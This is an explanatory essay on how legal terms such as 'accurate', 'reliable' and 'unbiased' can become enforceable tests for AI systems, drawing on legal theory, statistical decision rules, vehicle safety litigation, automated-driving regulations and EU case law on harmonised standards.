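# Turning legal terms such as "reliable" and "unbiased" into enforceable tests for AI systems

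## From a legal word to a pass mark

Many laws, contracts and court rules require artificial intelligence (AI) systems to be accurate, reliable or unbiased, but few state how to check. The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires makers of "high-risk" systems, including some medical software and law enforcement tools, to design them to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy", as worded on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets out how federal agencies should buy language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, and states the aim as "reliable outputs free from harmful ideological biases". A company that wants to sell in either market needs to know what score on what test would be good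 enough, but neither phrase specifies this.

### Open texture

Some of this vagueness is unavoidable. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), using a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but the word "vehicle" alone does not settle whether it covers bicycles or roller skates. Hart called this open texture, meaning that a legal term's wording leaves its application to new cases undecided. Better drafting reduces this uncertainty but cannot remove it, because any definition uses general words that also need interpreting.

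Hart traced the problem to two handicaps that all lawmakers share. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they have not fully decided what they want. A lawmaker who banned vehicles to preserve quiet never weighed that quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. When a toy car turns up, somebody has to choose between them, and the choice makes the rule's aim more definite.

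The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that Hart relied too much on the meaning of single words, even in the easy cases. A wartime truck mounted on a pedestal in the park as a memorial is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but whether the ban on vehicles covers it depends on the ban's purpose. On Fuller's view, nobody could say what "accurate" requires of an AI system without asking what the system is for.

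"Reliable" and "appropriate" are much more open-ended than "vehicle". They resemble two other phrases in Hart's chapter, a "fair rate" and a "safe system" of work. Extreme cases are easy to judge. For example, a diagnostic tool that does no better than a coin toss is clearly not accurate enough. Hart thought that cases between the extremes allow only reasonable compromises between competing interests, with no uniquely correct answer.

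### Rules and standards

Lawyers call "do not exceed 50 km/h" a rule and "drive carefully" a standard. ("Standard" can also mean a technical document from a standards body, a sense used below.) *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by timing, since lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court gives a standard its content afterwards. A rule takes more work to write, because someone has to investigate and decide in advance, but less work to follow and apply. That favours rules for conduct that recurs often in much the same form.

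The case for standards is that they adapt to circumstances. Under a 50 km/h limit, a careful driver doing 55 on an empty road breaks the law, while someone doing 50 in thick fog does not. Hart warned that lawmakers who fix a meaning too early settle "in the dark" questions that people can only judge sensibly once they arise. This is a serious argument for AI, which changes every few months, because a numerical limit set for last year's systems may be trivial or meaningless for this year's.

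A legal standard without a number can be too vague to enforce, as happened with Montana's speed limit. State law capped driving speed at whatever was "reasonable and proper" under the conditions. It listed factors such as traffic, brakes and road surface, but gave no number. In March 1996 a patrolman followed Rudy Stanko's new Camaro for about eight miles at a steady 85 miles per hour, on a dry road in light traffic, and wrote a ticket. When the Montana Supreme Court heard the case, *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the justices asked the state's attorney general what speed would have been lawful there, and he replied, "I cannot give you a number." The court held the speed provision void for vagueness by four votes to three. Drivers had no fair notice of the limit, and some 190 officers each had to apply their own. The list of factors did not help, because the legislature had never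 indicated how to weigh one against another.

The dissenters had a point. Chief Justice Turnage observed that Montanans had lived with the provision for 43 years without trouble, though a national numerical limit also applied for about half of that time. Justice Regnier thought 85 was plainly too fast for a narrow road with steep hills and frost heaves, whatever the limit might be elsewhere. The Montana Supreme Court's ruling was also narrow. It concerned criminal punishment for speed alone and left the offences of reckless and careless driving untouched. Vague standards can therefore survive in law, but they are most open to challenge where the state punishes people for breaching them. Montana switched to a numerical limit of 75 miles per hour on interstate highways, as reported in Deseret News' *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn*.

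### The chain from word to consequence

Turning a standard into a test takes a series of decisions, each depending on the one before. A speed limit is a convenient example because someone has already made all of them.

| Link | What someone must settle | In a speed limit | Who usually settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal word | Which term binds the parties | "Safe" driving | Legislature, or the buyer in a contract |
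| Property | What the term means for this kind of product | Speed | Regulator or standards body; a court in a dispute |
| Metric | Which quantity expresses the property | Kilometres per hour | Standards body or vendor |
| Test data and procedure | Which cases the tester uses, and how | A radar reading at the roadside | Standards body, laboratory or vendor |
| Threshold | Which value separates a pass from a fail | 50 | Legislature, regulator or standards body; otherwise the vendor |
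| Decision rule | How measurement uncertainty affects the verdict | A ticket only above 50 plus a margin for instrument error | Regulator, standards body or the contracting parties |
| Consequence | What follows a fail | A fine | Legislature, contract or court |

Montana in 1996 had a property, a metric, a way of measuring and a penalty. It had no threshold.

Hart described two ways of filling such gaps. A legislature can have a specialist body decide what counts as a "safe system" in each industry before anyone faces a penalty. Or it can leave people to judge for themselves and let courts correct them afterwards, as with "due care" in negligence law. In the second case, people may learn what the standard required only after they have broken it.

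European product law mostly follows the first course. Legislators state the result they want, and standards bodies write the methods for showing that a product achieves it. A harmonised standard is one written at the European Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal. A firm that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities take the product to meet the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Next, the maker or an outside body shows that the product meets the law through a procedure called conformity assessment.

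It is less clear who should set the threshold for AI. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that no general AI standard can do it, since a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They would leave the numbers to separate documents for each sector. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, are more doubtful, because European standards bodies tend to avoid hard questions of value. The key choices will therefore probably fall to companies, and enforcement agencies will judge the results later. Most makers of high-risk systems are also allowed to carry out their own conformity assessment. A company in that position sets the threshold and decides whether its own system meets it, and the word "appropriate" constrains it very little until a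 regulator or court intervenes. American procurement has a similar gap, since the Office of Management and Budget provides for terminating contracts but sets no pass mark for a model's outputs.

### What "reliable" and "unbiased" can mean

Many disputes begin at the second link, from word to property. "Reliable" has at least four meanings. A reliable system may be one that rarely fails, or one that responds consistently to similar inputs. A chatbot that gives the same wrong answer every time meets the second definition but not the first. A reliable measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it. In a courtroom, reliable evidence is sound enough for a judge or jury to base a decision on.

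"Unbiased" is worse. Applied to an AI system, it can mean any of these:

- The system selects the same share of each group, for example of men and of women.
- The system makes mistakes equally often for each group.
- A given score means the same thing for every group, so that people with a risk score of 70% turn out to be risky equally often whichever group they belong to.
- The system does not reproduce stereotypes, such as assuming that nurses are women.
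- The system does not favour one political side.

Statisticians also use "unbiased" to mean free from systematic error, and Tech Policy Press' *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks to Public Procurement* distinguishes that sense from "non-discriminatory". The meanings can conflict. Suppose that 40 of 100 applicants from one group are qualified for a job, and 20 of 100 from another. A hiring tool that makes no errors would select exactly those 40 and 20 applicants. Its error rate would be zero for both groups, but its selection rate would be twice as high for the first group. Whether the tool is biased depends on which property the legal term refers to, and testing cannot determine that.

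### Errors, validity and repeatability

A system that sorts cases into "yes" and "no" can give a wrong "yes", called a false positive, or a wrong "no", called a false negative. A skin-cancer app gives a false positive when it flags a healthy mole as melanoma, and a false negative when it labels a melanoma harmless. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss an app advertised as 99.8% accurate and point out that such a figure can mean little, because melanoma is rare. If 20 people in a group of 10,000 have melanoma, a program that always answers "no melanoma" misses all 20 cases but is still 99.8% accurate, because it is right about the other 9,980 people.

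The arithmetic is correct, but the test lacks validity, meaning that it does not measure what it is said to measure. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the ability to find a rare disease. Recall, the share of real melanomas that the system finds, is a better one, and the program above scores zero on it. But a program that flags everybody scores 100% on recall while producing 9,980 false positives. Somebody must decide how many needless examinations are acceptable for each cancer detected. A developer can build that decision into the metric by multiplying one kind of error by a weight, but this assumes that a patient's death and a clinic's time belong on one scale, which some ethicists deny.

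Validity also depends on the test data. The test cases have to resemble the people on whom doctors will use the system, including the smaller groups among them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that when a dataset holds several photographs of the same patient, it can be better to divide the data by patient than by photograph, because the aim is to predict performance on new patients. The right threshold also depends on how the system will be used. An app that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups should do better than the dermatologist, whereas one that only supports a family doctor might be acceptable with a lower score.

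Repeatability is the separate question of whether a test gives the same result when someone runs it again under the same conditions. For a steel beam, this depends mostly on the measuring instrument. With AI, the product itself may vary, since many models produce different outputs from identical inputs. Bisconti and Galisai therefore ask for stable measured properties rather than identical outputs. A laboratory would fix what it can for a first measurement, then vary the conditions in a controlled way and report how much the score changes. A chatbot may word its answer differently each time and still pass if its rate of correct answers stays stable.

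### When 950 out of 1,000 is a pass

Suppose a contract requires a system to answer at least 95% of some class of questions correctly. A tester draws 1,000 questions at random from that class, and the system answers 950 correctly. The score is exactly 95%, but another 1,000 questions would probably have given a slightly different score.

A confidence interval measures that uncertainty as a range, calculated from the test data, that covers the true value in a stated share of repeated tests, usually 95%. (This 95% is unrelated to the 95% in the contract.) The standard error of the score is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives 93.6% to 96.4%. An exact calculation, which does not rely on the bell-curve approximation, gives roughly 93.5% to 96.3%. So the true rate could easily be a point above or below the threshold. The interval accounts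 only for chance in which questions were sampled. If the questions are unlike those real users ask, the true figure may lie well outside it.

Whether the system passes depends on the decision rule, which turns a measured value and its uncertainty into a verdict. Testing laboratories have dealt with this problem for decades, and ILAC, their global accreditation association, sets out the main options in *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019). Under simple acceptance, the tester only compares the score with the threshold, so 950 is a pass. This is also called "shared risk", because a product that measures exactly at the limit may have as much as a 50% chance of being on the wrong side of it.

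The alternative is a guard band, a safety margin between the legal threshold and the score the tester will accept. If the whole interval has to lie above 95%, the system needs 964 correct answers, and 950 is a fail. A guard band can also sit below the threshold. ILAC gives the example of speeding tickets, where the police need high confidence that the driver broke the limit. If a government buyer had to prove a breach to that standard, the system would fail only with about 935 correct answers or fewer. From 936 to 963, the result depends on whether compliance or a breach has to be proved.

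UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from Britain's accreditation body, is stricter and rejects simple acceptance on its own as a valid decision rule. This is hard to dispute if a decision rule must, by definition, account for uncertainty. One remedy is to cap the test's uncertainty, which for a question-and-answer test means requiring a minimum number of questions. A system that answers 960 of 1,000 questions correctly fails the stricter guard-band rule, while one that answers 9,600 of 10,000 correctly passes, with an interval of about 95.6% to 96.4%. Because the same measurement can pass under one rule and fail under another, ILAC expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before anyone takes a measurement.

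## Vehicle safety tests that had to be "objective"

United States law has entitled car makers to a checkable test since 1966, although they cannot negotiate a decision rule with the government as a laboratory's customer can with the laboratory. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 requires every federal vehicle standard to be "practicable", to "meet the need for motor vehicle safety" and to be "stated in objective terms". A manufacturer that breaches a standard risks heavy fines and a recall. Two lawsuits in the 1970s settled much of what makes a test "objective", and regulators of self-driving cars now face the same problem of defining an objective test.

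### The crash dummy

*Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, arose from an attempt to make airbags compulsory. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes federal vehicle safety standards, had evidence that only 20 to 30% of people wore lap belts and only 1 to 5% wore a lap belt with a shoulder harness. It therefore rewrote Standard 208, on protecting people in crashes, to require that by August 1975 new cars protect occupants who took no action, which in practice meant installing airbags.

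A car would pass or fail based on what happened to dummies inside it in tests such as a 30-mile-per-hour head-on crash into a fixed barrier. Instruments in the dummy recorded the forces on its head and chest, and the standard set limits for them. The problem was the dummy, which NHTSA had specified by citing J963, a recommended practice of the Society of Automotive Engineers.

Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and a group of importers argued that this dummy would not give consistent results. The court agreed and listed three faults. J963 allowed the neck to be anything from very stiff to very flexible, and its stiffness affected the forces on the head. It specified the chest so loosely that two compliant dummies could record widely different decelerations. It also lacked specific requirements for the head, which held one of the measuring instruments. Because of these faults, a car could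 pass with the manufacturer's dummy and fail with the government's.

Hardly anyone defended J963. The engineers' own subcommittee regarded it as a guide, written in general terms for a research tool, and NHTSA had admitted that it did not define everything relevant about a dummy. The agency instead assured manufacturers that it would not hold a failed government test against a car if a properly run company test showed a pass and NHTSA concluded that differences between the dummies explained the discrepancy. The court called this assurance "illusory" because the result would then depend on an investigation by officials, when it was supposed to depend on instrument readings.

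The judges then defined "objective" by three conditions:

- The test must be capable of giving identical results when someone exactly duplicates the conditions.
- A rational test procedure must be able to demonstrate compliance decisively.
- Compliance must depend on readings from measuring instruments and not on people's opinions.

Judge Miller, who dissented on this point, thought Congress had meant only "measurable" when it wrote "objective". Standard 208 also had a rollover test in which the dummy had to stay inside the car, which an inspector would check by looking. Miller warned that the majority's definition would invalidate even that simple check. This is a fair criticism, since people can see quite reliably whether an arm is sticking out of a window. Miller also thought that NHTSA could set the injury limits first and specify the dummy's design later. The majority had the better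 argument here, because a company cannot design an airbag to keep chest deceleration below a limit if nobody has decided how stiff the dummy's chest is.

The ruling left most of the standard alone. The court held that NHTSA could force manufacturers to develop new technology but could not make them invent the measuring device at the same time. It struck down the paragraph that specified the dummy, and it postponed compulsory airbags until a reasonable time after NHTSA issued a better specification. In 1973 the transportation secretary, Claude Brinegar, wrote to a senator that the dummy had become NHTSA's main concern and that the agency had put a new specification out for comment. The final version, issued that August, defined the design with engineering drawings and added checks on how the head, neck and chest respond to set impacts. Airbags did not become compulsory in all new cars until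 the late 1990s, mostly because of later policy changes.

### Truck brakes

The Ninth Circuit's *Paccar Inc v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978) concerned a test that was objective but still unusable. Standard 121 required heavy trucks with air brakes to stop from 60 miles per hour within a set distance, without locking their wheels for more than a moment. NHTSA first proposed 217 feet, then relaxed the limit in four steps to 293 feet. To comply, manufacturers needed stronger front brakes and antilock devices, which were new to trucks.

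How quickly a truck stops depends on the road's grip. NHTSA expressed grip as a "skid number", with 75 for a dry surface and 30 for a wet one. The skid number of a test track drifts with time and use, and the manufacturers argued that this made the test subjective. The court applied the *Chrysler* definition and disagreed, because identical conditions would give identical results, even if such conditions were hard to create.

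But the test was not practicable. A company could not be sure that its track matched the government's, so to be safe it would have to test on a more slippery surface than the regulation required. NHTSA replied that it already allowed for this by running its own tests on a stickier surface, with a skid number of 85. This guard band favoured the manufacturers, but it was not in the regulation. The judges held that manufacturers were entitled to "testing criteria that they can rely upon with certainty". They also wanted formal criteria for the time between tests, the permitted duration of wheel lockup and the curves in the track.

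Many smaller firms built dump trucks or cement mixers on another company's chassis and could not afford to road-test every vehicle. NHTSA suggested that calculations or tests of sample vehicles might be enough. The court required NHTSA to specify an acceptable alternative, partly because future officials might view the suggestion differently.

The judges were more worried about what happened after trucks left the factory. Consolidated Freightways, a haulage company, spot-checked its trailers and found that 65% of the antilock devices malfunctioned. General Motors found 59% out of operation in its own check. When the antilock failed, the stronger front brakes could make a truck swerve or jackknife, so a truck built to the new standard might be more dangerous than an old one. NHTSA had tested three tractor-trailers between June and September 1975. The court held the 60 mph stopping distances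 invalid until the agency had more convincing evidence that the equipped trucks were safe in use. In *FMVSS Interpretation*, NHTSA's Levin (1978) explained to a trailer maker that the rest of the standard had mostly survived. NHTSA required antilock brakes on heavy trucks again in 1995.

### A simulated driver

UN Regulation 157 comes from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules apply well beyond Europe. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which can steer, accelerate and brake a car on motorways at up to 130 km/h. An active system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and the regulation uses a simulated human driver as the standard the system must match.

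Whether a crash is "preventable" depends on who is driving, so an annex to the regulation gives two computer models of a "competent and careful human driver" as guidance. If the model avoids a crash in a simulated dangerous situation, the crash counts as preventable and the automated system has to avoid it too. If the model crashes, the crash counts as unpreventable, though under the annex, automated systems are still expected to avoid some of these crashes.

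One of the models can only brake in an emergency. When another car cuts in from the next lane, it works as follows, using values from the March 2023 text:

1. It ignores the other car until that car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, because drivers normally wander that much.
2. It then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk. The situation counts as dangerous if the cars are less than two seconds from colliding.
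3. It takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
4. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared, on a road with good grip. Once the other car is fully in front, the model can reach 0.85 g.

Suppose the model is driving at 60 km/h and a car doing 30 km/h cuts in. The gap closes at 8.3 metres per second, so it shrinks by 9.6 metres in the 1.15 seconds before braking begins, and by roughly another 7 metres while the model brakes to the other car's speed. The model therefore needs a gap of about 16.5 metres when the other car strays too far from the middle of its lane. A crash was preventable if the gap at that moment was 20 metres, but not if it was 12.

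The other model checks whether the two cars' paths will conflict, and then whether the gap is long enough to stop comfortably if the car in front brakes hard. It also has a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, but it brakes in proportion to the risk, gently at first and up to 6 metres per second squared if a crash is close. In the same example, the annex's formula would make it start braking once the gap fell below about 46 metres, whereas the emergency-braking model does not class the situation as dangerous until the gap is about 17 metres. Because one model brakes earlier and the other harder, they can give different results on whether a particular crash was preventable. The annex allows guidance from either.

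The body of the regulation sets a separate, binding formula for cut-ins by slower cars. The time left before impact is measured when the intruding car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The system must avoid a collision if that time is more than *v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds, where *v* is the closing speed in metres per second. This requirement applies only if the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the tyre reached that point. The gap shrinks while the system brakes at a steady 6 metres per second squared to match the other car's speed, and the fraction is the time the gap would take to shrink by the same distance if the system did not brake. In the example, the formula gives 1.04 seconds, or a gap of about 8.7 metres.

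This comes close to what the Sixth Circuit asked for in 1972. Two laboratories that enter the same speeds and distances will get the same answer, and no official has to give an opinion. But that doesn't show that the simulated drivers resemble careful people, and nobody had checked this against real emergencies before 2025. That year, *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* simulated what each model would have done in 38 recorded near-crashes in which another car had cut in. One model generally braked later than the real drivers had, and crashed in some of the events where they had avoided a collision. The other generally braked much earlier than the real drivers.

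The late-braking model is the bigger concern for safety, because using it as the standard would excuse an automated car for crashes that ordinary people avoided. The sample does make the human drivers look somewhat better than they are, since it contains only events that ended without a crash. But the two models err in opposite directions, so they can hardly both represent the same careful driver.

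### "Careful and competent" without the numbers

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 describes the required level of safety in words and sets no numerical threshold. It requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and Britain's roads should be safer with them than without them. The government must consider the principles when it decides whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The government has pointed out that a careful driver is a higher standard than an average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted.

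The phrase has a long history in British criminal law, where careless driving means driving below the level expected of "a competent and careful driver". Courts have applied that test to individual drivers for years without needing a reaction time in milliseconds. The test is harder to apply to a fleet of self-driving taxis, which might have far fewer crashes per mile than careful humans and still occasionally hit something that any careful human would have seen. Regulation 157 would count such a crash as a failure if it happened in a situation the regulation covers. The British wording could support either a pass or a fail, and the principles will have to settle the question or leave it to whoever authorises the vehicles. The government took evidence on the principles in the summer of 2025. At that time, it planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

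The UN has also moved away from a fixed model. On June 24, 2026, its vehicle standards forum adopted rules for fully driverless vehicles, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts because countries belong to different treaties. The first is a global technical regulation, which countries including the United States can write into national law in whole or in part. The second is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and it was not yet in force in early December 2026. In a notice of July 30, the United Nations (2026) gave those countries six months to object. The second text will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object, so it can be adopted at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

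These rules keep the competent and careful driver as the minimum level of safety but do not prescribe a single way to calculate it. Draft wording for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the driver as a general concept, asks manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply it, and does not presume that any approach is better than another. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a proposal from May of that year, takes a similar approach. A company could use a simulated driver like those in Regulation 157, or assess the vehicle's behaviour in some other way. The guidance is unfinished and could be adopted in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

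### What a repeatable test can miss

The main argument for giving up a fixed test is that any list of scenarios covers too little of what happens on roads. Regulation 157's simulated drivers deal with three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead changes lane to reveal something slower or stationary, or the car ahead brakes suddenly. Covering only these may be tolerable on a motorway, but a driverless taxi in a city also meets cyclists, roadworks, police officers directing traffic by hand, and combinations of these that no one has anticipated. Companies also know the listed scenarios in advance and can tune their systems to them. The regulation itself acknowledges that a system may not fully manage collision risk in conditions other than those it describes.

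Airbag deaths had already shown that a repeatable test can miss serious dangers. For many years the main dummy in the frontal crash test represented an average-sized man. By the 1990s its results were repeatable, but airbags that protected it were killing some children and small adults who sat too close. In 1998 Congress ordered a change, and NHTSA then required tests with dummies of different sizes. The car makers in *Chrysler* had also complained that the dummy was a poor predictor of how a human body responds. The court did not rule on this question of validity, because it had already found the dummy too loosely specified to give repeatable results.

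The new UN rules require a "safety case", which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. The manufacturer has to draw on simulation, track tests and road tests, and to run a safety management system. Monitoring and reporting continue after the vehicles are on sale, according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a summary of the global regulation. In principle, a safety case can address any hazard that its writers or reviewers think of, and monitoring can catch some of those they missed. Monitoring is also hard to do without, because proving a very low crash rate in advance would take an impractical number of failure-free kilometres. *Paccar* supports the need for monitoring, because the antilock failures appeared in use and not at the factory.

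This reply creates a legal problem, though, because whether an argument is convincing is a matter of expert opinion, which the Sixth Circuit ruled out as a basis for compliance. The American statute still requires standards "stated in objective terms". NHTSA could probably require manufacturers to write a safety case and report crashes, since anyone can check whether they have done so. But a standard that failed a car because officials found its safety case weak would be much easier to challenge in court. Before the UN vote, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked the public about possible conflicts with existing US standards. Another problem is that monitoring often detects a fault only after somebody has been hurt.

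A regulator can combine the two approaches, using fixed tests as a minimum and a safety case for everything else. Regulation 157 already works somewhat like this. Approval authorities run the tests, but they also review the manufacturer's safety documents and make spot checks. China is taking a similar approach with the new rules. Its representative told the UN working group in January 2026 that China's own regulation would build on the global draft and add more detailed provisions.

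## How European courts treat technical standards

American vehicle regulations include their own tests, so a car maker that objects to a test can challenge the regulation. The European Union (EU) leaves most tests out of its product laws and asks private organisations to write them as technical standards. European courts have therefore had to decide how much legal force these standards have and whether they bind people who have never been able to read them.

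### Essential requirements

Since 1985, under a policy called the New Approach, EU legislators have limited product laws to "essential requirements", the results a product must achieve. The European Commission described how harmonised standards fill in the detail in its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry about AI standards:

1. The Commission sends a request to one or more of the three recognised standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI.
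2. Their committees write the standard. Commission officials can attend and advise, but they do not draft the text.
3. The Commission checks whether the finished standard matches its request and the law.
4. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, though not the text.

The presumption of conformity applies from then on, and its main benefit is market access. National authorities must let the product circulate and cannot add their own requirements. Germany lost a case in 2014 over extra rules it had imposed on construction products.

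The presumption protects only products that actually comply. In 2013 Sweden banned a type of pinsetter, the machine that resets bowling pins, partly because its walkways for workers were 190 mm wide. The manufacturer, Brunswick, had declared that the machine met a harmonised standard but had not followed the standard properly. The EU's General Court rejected Brunswick's challenge in 2021, according to the Court of Justice's judgment on a later appeal, *Brunswick Bowling Products v Commission* (2023). Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a company that relies on one must apply it correctly.

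Authorities can also act against a product that complies. Under a "safeguard clause", a country that finds a machine dangerous must take it off the market and tell the Commission, which decides whether the measure was justified. If the standard itself is the problem, a member state or the European Parliament can make a formal objection. The Commission then keeps, restricts or withdraws the standard's reference in the Official Journal.

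### An "adequate" distance from the blade

*GGP Italy v Commission* (2017), a General Court ruling about a lawnmower, shows how much an authority must prove. EU machinery law requires guards to be "located at an adequate distance from the danger zone". A 2006 harmonised standard for electric mowers set no minimum distance between the blade's edge and the rear wall of its housing, but the 2010 version set a minimum of 120 mm. Global Garden Products, an Italian company, was still making a mower to the 2006 standard in 2013, and a Slovenian laboratory measured the distance on that mower at 87 mm. Latvia acted to stop sales, and in 2015 the Commission declared the ban justified.

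The case depended on when the older standard had lost its effect. The Commission argued that the 2006 standard belonged to an earlier machinery law and had lapsed with it in December 2009. But the Commission had stated in its own notice in the Official Journal that an old standard generally kept its effect until the standards body withdrew it, which happened here on September 1, 2013. The company said it had stopped making the mower by then. The judges held that people must be able to foresee how the law applies to them, and that the mower had therefore kept its presumption of conformity. They annulled the Commission's decision.

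The judges did not find that the mower was safe. Meeting the standard gave the company "merely a presumption", and Latvia or the Commission could have shown that 87 mm was inadequate in itself. But they had the burden of proof and had relied only on the newer standard. Latvia still had no other evidence when the Commission reconsidered the case, and *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/1892* (2018) declared the ban unjustified.

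Products built to an old threshold are therefore not unlawful just because a new one exists. For more than two years, manufacturers could choose between a standard with a numerical threshold and one without. This overlap gives companies time to redesign their products, but it also lets them rely on the old standard well after engineers have agreed on a stricter one. The Commission can shorten the overlap by publishing an earlier end date.

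### Cracked floors in Dublin

The presumption does not protect a manufacturer from claims by its customers. James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin on a 225 mm layer of crushed stone supplied by Irish Asphalt. Cracks appeared in the floors and ceilings and made the building unusable. The builder spent €1.5 million on repairs and sued Irish Asphalt. The Irish High Court found that the stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell when it reacts with air and water. Tests showed that stone taken from the building failed the Irish version of a harmonised standard, particularly on sulphur content.

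Ireland's Supreme Court rejected the supplier's appeal under Irish law, but asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, whether EU law changed the result. It asked whether a buyer could prove a breach only with the test methods named in the standard, carried out when the stone was produced or supplied. It also asked whether an Irish court had to presume that stone made to the standard was of the "merchantable quality" that Irish sales law required.

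EU law presumed that construction products meeting a harmonised standard were fit for use. In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice held that this presumption existed to let products circulate between countries and did not govern contracts or how parties prove a breach of one. A company can therefore lawfully sell a product and still owe the buyer damages. The ruling was about construction products, but its reasoning would probably apply to an AI system that met a harmonised standard and failed to do what its contract promised.

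Before answering, the Court had to decide whether it could interpret a document written by a private body. It held that it could, because a harmonised standard "forms part of EU law". Compliance with the standard determines whether a product gets the presumption, and the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the drafting.

This phrase alarmed standards bodies and lawyers. *The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction* (van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin, 2017) says that people had until recently taken for granted that technical standards were voluntary and could never be part of EU law. *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (August 2020) read the judgment much more narrowly, as deciding only which questions national courts could send to the Court of Justice.

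### Free access

The narrow reading became hard to defend in March 2024, when the Court decided *Public.Resource.Org v Commission*. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards on toys. The Commission refused, in order to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell their documents. The General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

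The Court of Justice overturned both decisions. It repeated that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and this time the statement had consequences well beyond the Court's jurisdiction. The EU is based on the rule of law, which requires that everyone have free access to the law. The Court held that this public interest outweighed the commercial one. Euronews (2024) reported that the Commission must therefore provide harmonised standards to people who request them.

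The judges did not decide whether copyright protects standards. *ECJ strengthens the proven division of labour*, a response from Germany's standards body, DIN, took this to mean that the established system could continue. The same bodies can still write the standards, but their business of selling them is harder to sustain if readers can get some of them free.

### Cigarettes and the measuring machine

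The cigarette litigation concerned a precise, compulsory test that did not represent how people smoke. A 2014 EU directive limits the smoke from one cigarette to 10 mg of tar, 1 mg of nicotine and 10 mg of carbon monoxide. It requires laboratories to measure these using methods from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), in which a machine smokes the cigarette.

Cigarette filters have tiny ventilation holes. On the ISO machine the holes stay open, so air enters and dilutes the smoke. Smokers cover many of the holes with their fingers and lips. The Intense method tapes the holes shut and takes larger, more frequent puffs, which is closer to how people smoke. When the Dutch public health institute, RIVM, used it to test 100 kinds of cigarette, almost all exceeded the legal limits, by two to three times, according to a blog post from the medical publisher BMJ. At that ratio,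 a cigarette that yields 9 mg of tar under the ISO method would yield 18 to 27 mg under the Intense method. Some of the difference comes from the heavier puffing rather than the closed holes.

In 2018 a Dutch anti-smoking group, the Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation, and 14 other organisations asked the Dutch product safety regulator, the NVWA, to enforce the limits. The NVWA refused, so the foundation went to the Rotterdam District Court, which sent questions to the Court of Justice.

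The Court's first judgment, which it summarised in *Filter cigarettes* (2022), upheld the directive and its choice of method. The directive refers to the ISO methods in mandatory terms and mentions no others. Tobacco companies had taken part in writing those methods, but the Court did not consider their participation alone a reason to strike down the provision.

But the EU had never published the ISO standards in the Official Journal. Under the principle of legal certainty, a rule can bind the general public only if people can find out what it requires. The Court held that the methods bound manufacturers, who had access to them through the standards bodies, but not the general public, including health campaigners. For everyone else, a suitable method had to measure what a cigarette releases when smoked "as intended", and the Dutch court would have to decide what that meant. The awkward result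 was that manufacturers had to use a method whose measurements the foundation did not have to accept.

The Rotterdam court ruled for the foundation on November 4, 2022. It held that the ISO standards were not enforceable against the foundation, and that the ISO method conflicted with the directive because it did not adequately account for the blocked holes. It gave the NVWA six weeks to start ensuring that manufacturers followed the law (DutchNews.nl, 2022). The NVWA, the Dutch health ministry and tobacco companies including Philip Morris and British American Tobacco took the case to a higher tribunal, which sent new questions to the Court of Justice.

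The foundation had read the standards by April 21, 2026, when the second judgment, *Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (2026), decided the point against it. The Court held that people who have had access to the official text cannot demand another method because the text is missing from the Official Journal. It also held that everyone must be able to consult such standards free of charge. According to the Court's press release, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), the EU has to pay for this access, even where intellectual property rights protect the text. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment and noted that it again left copyright untouched.

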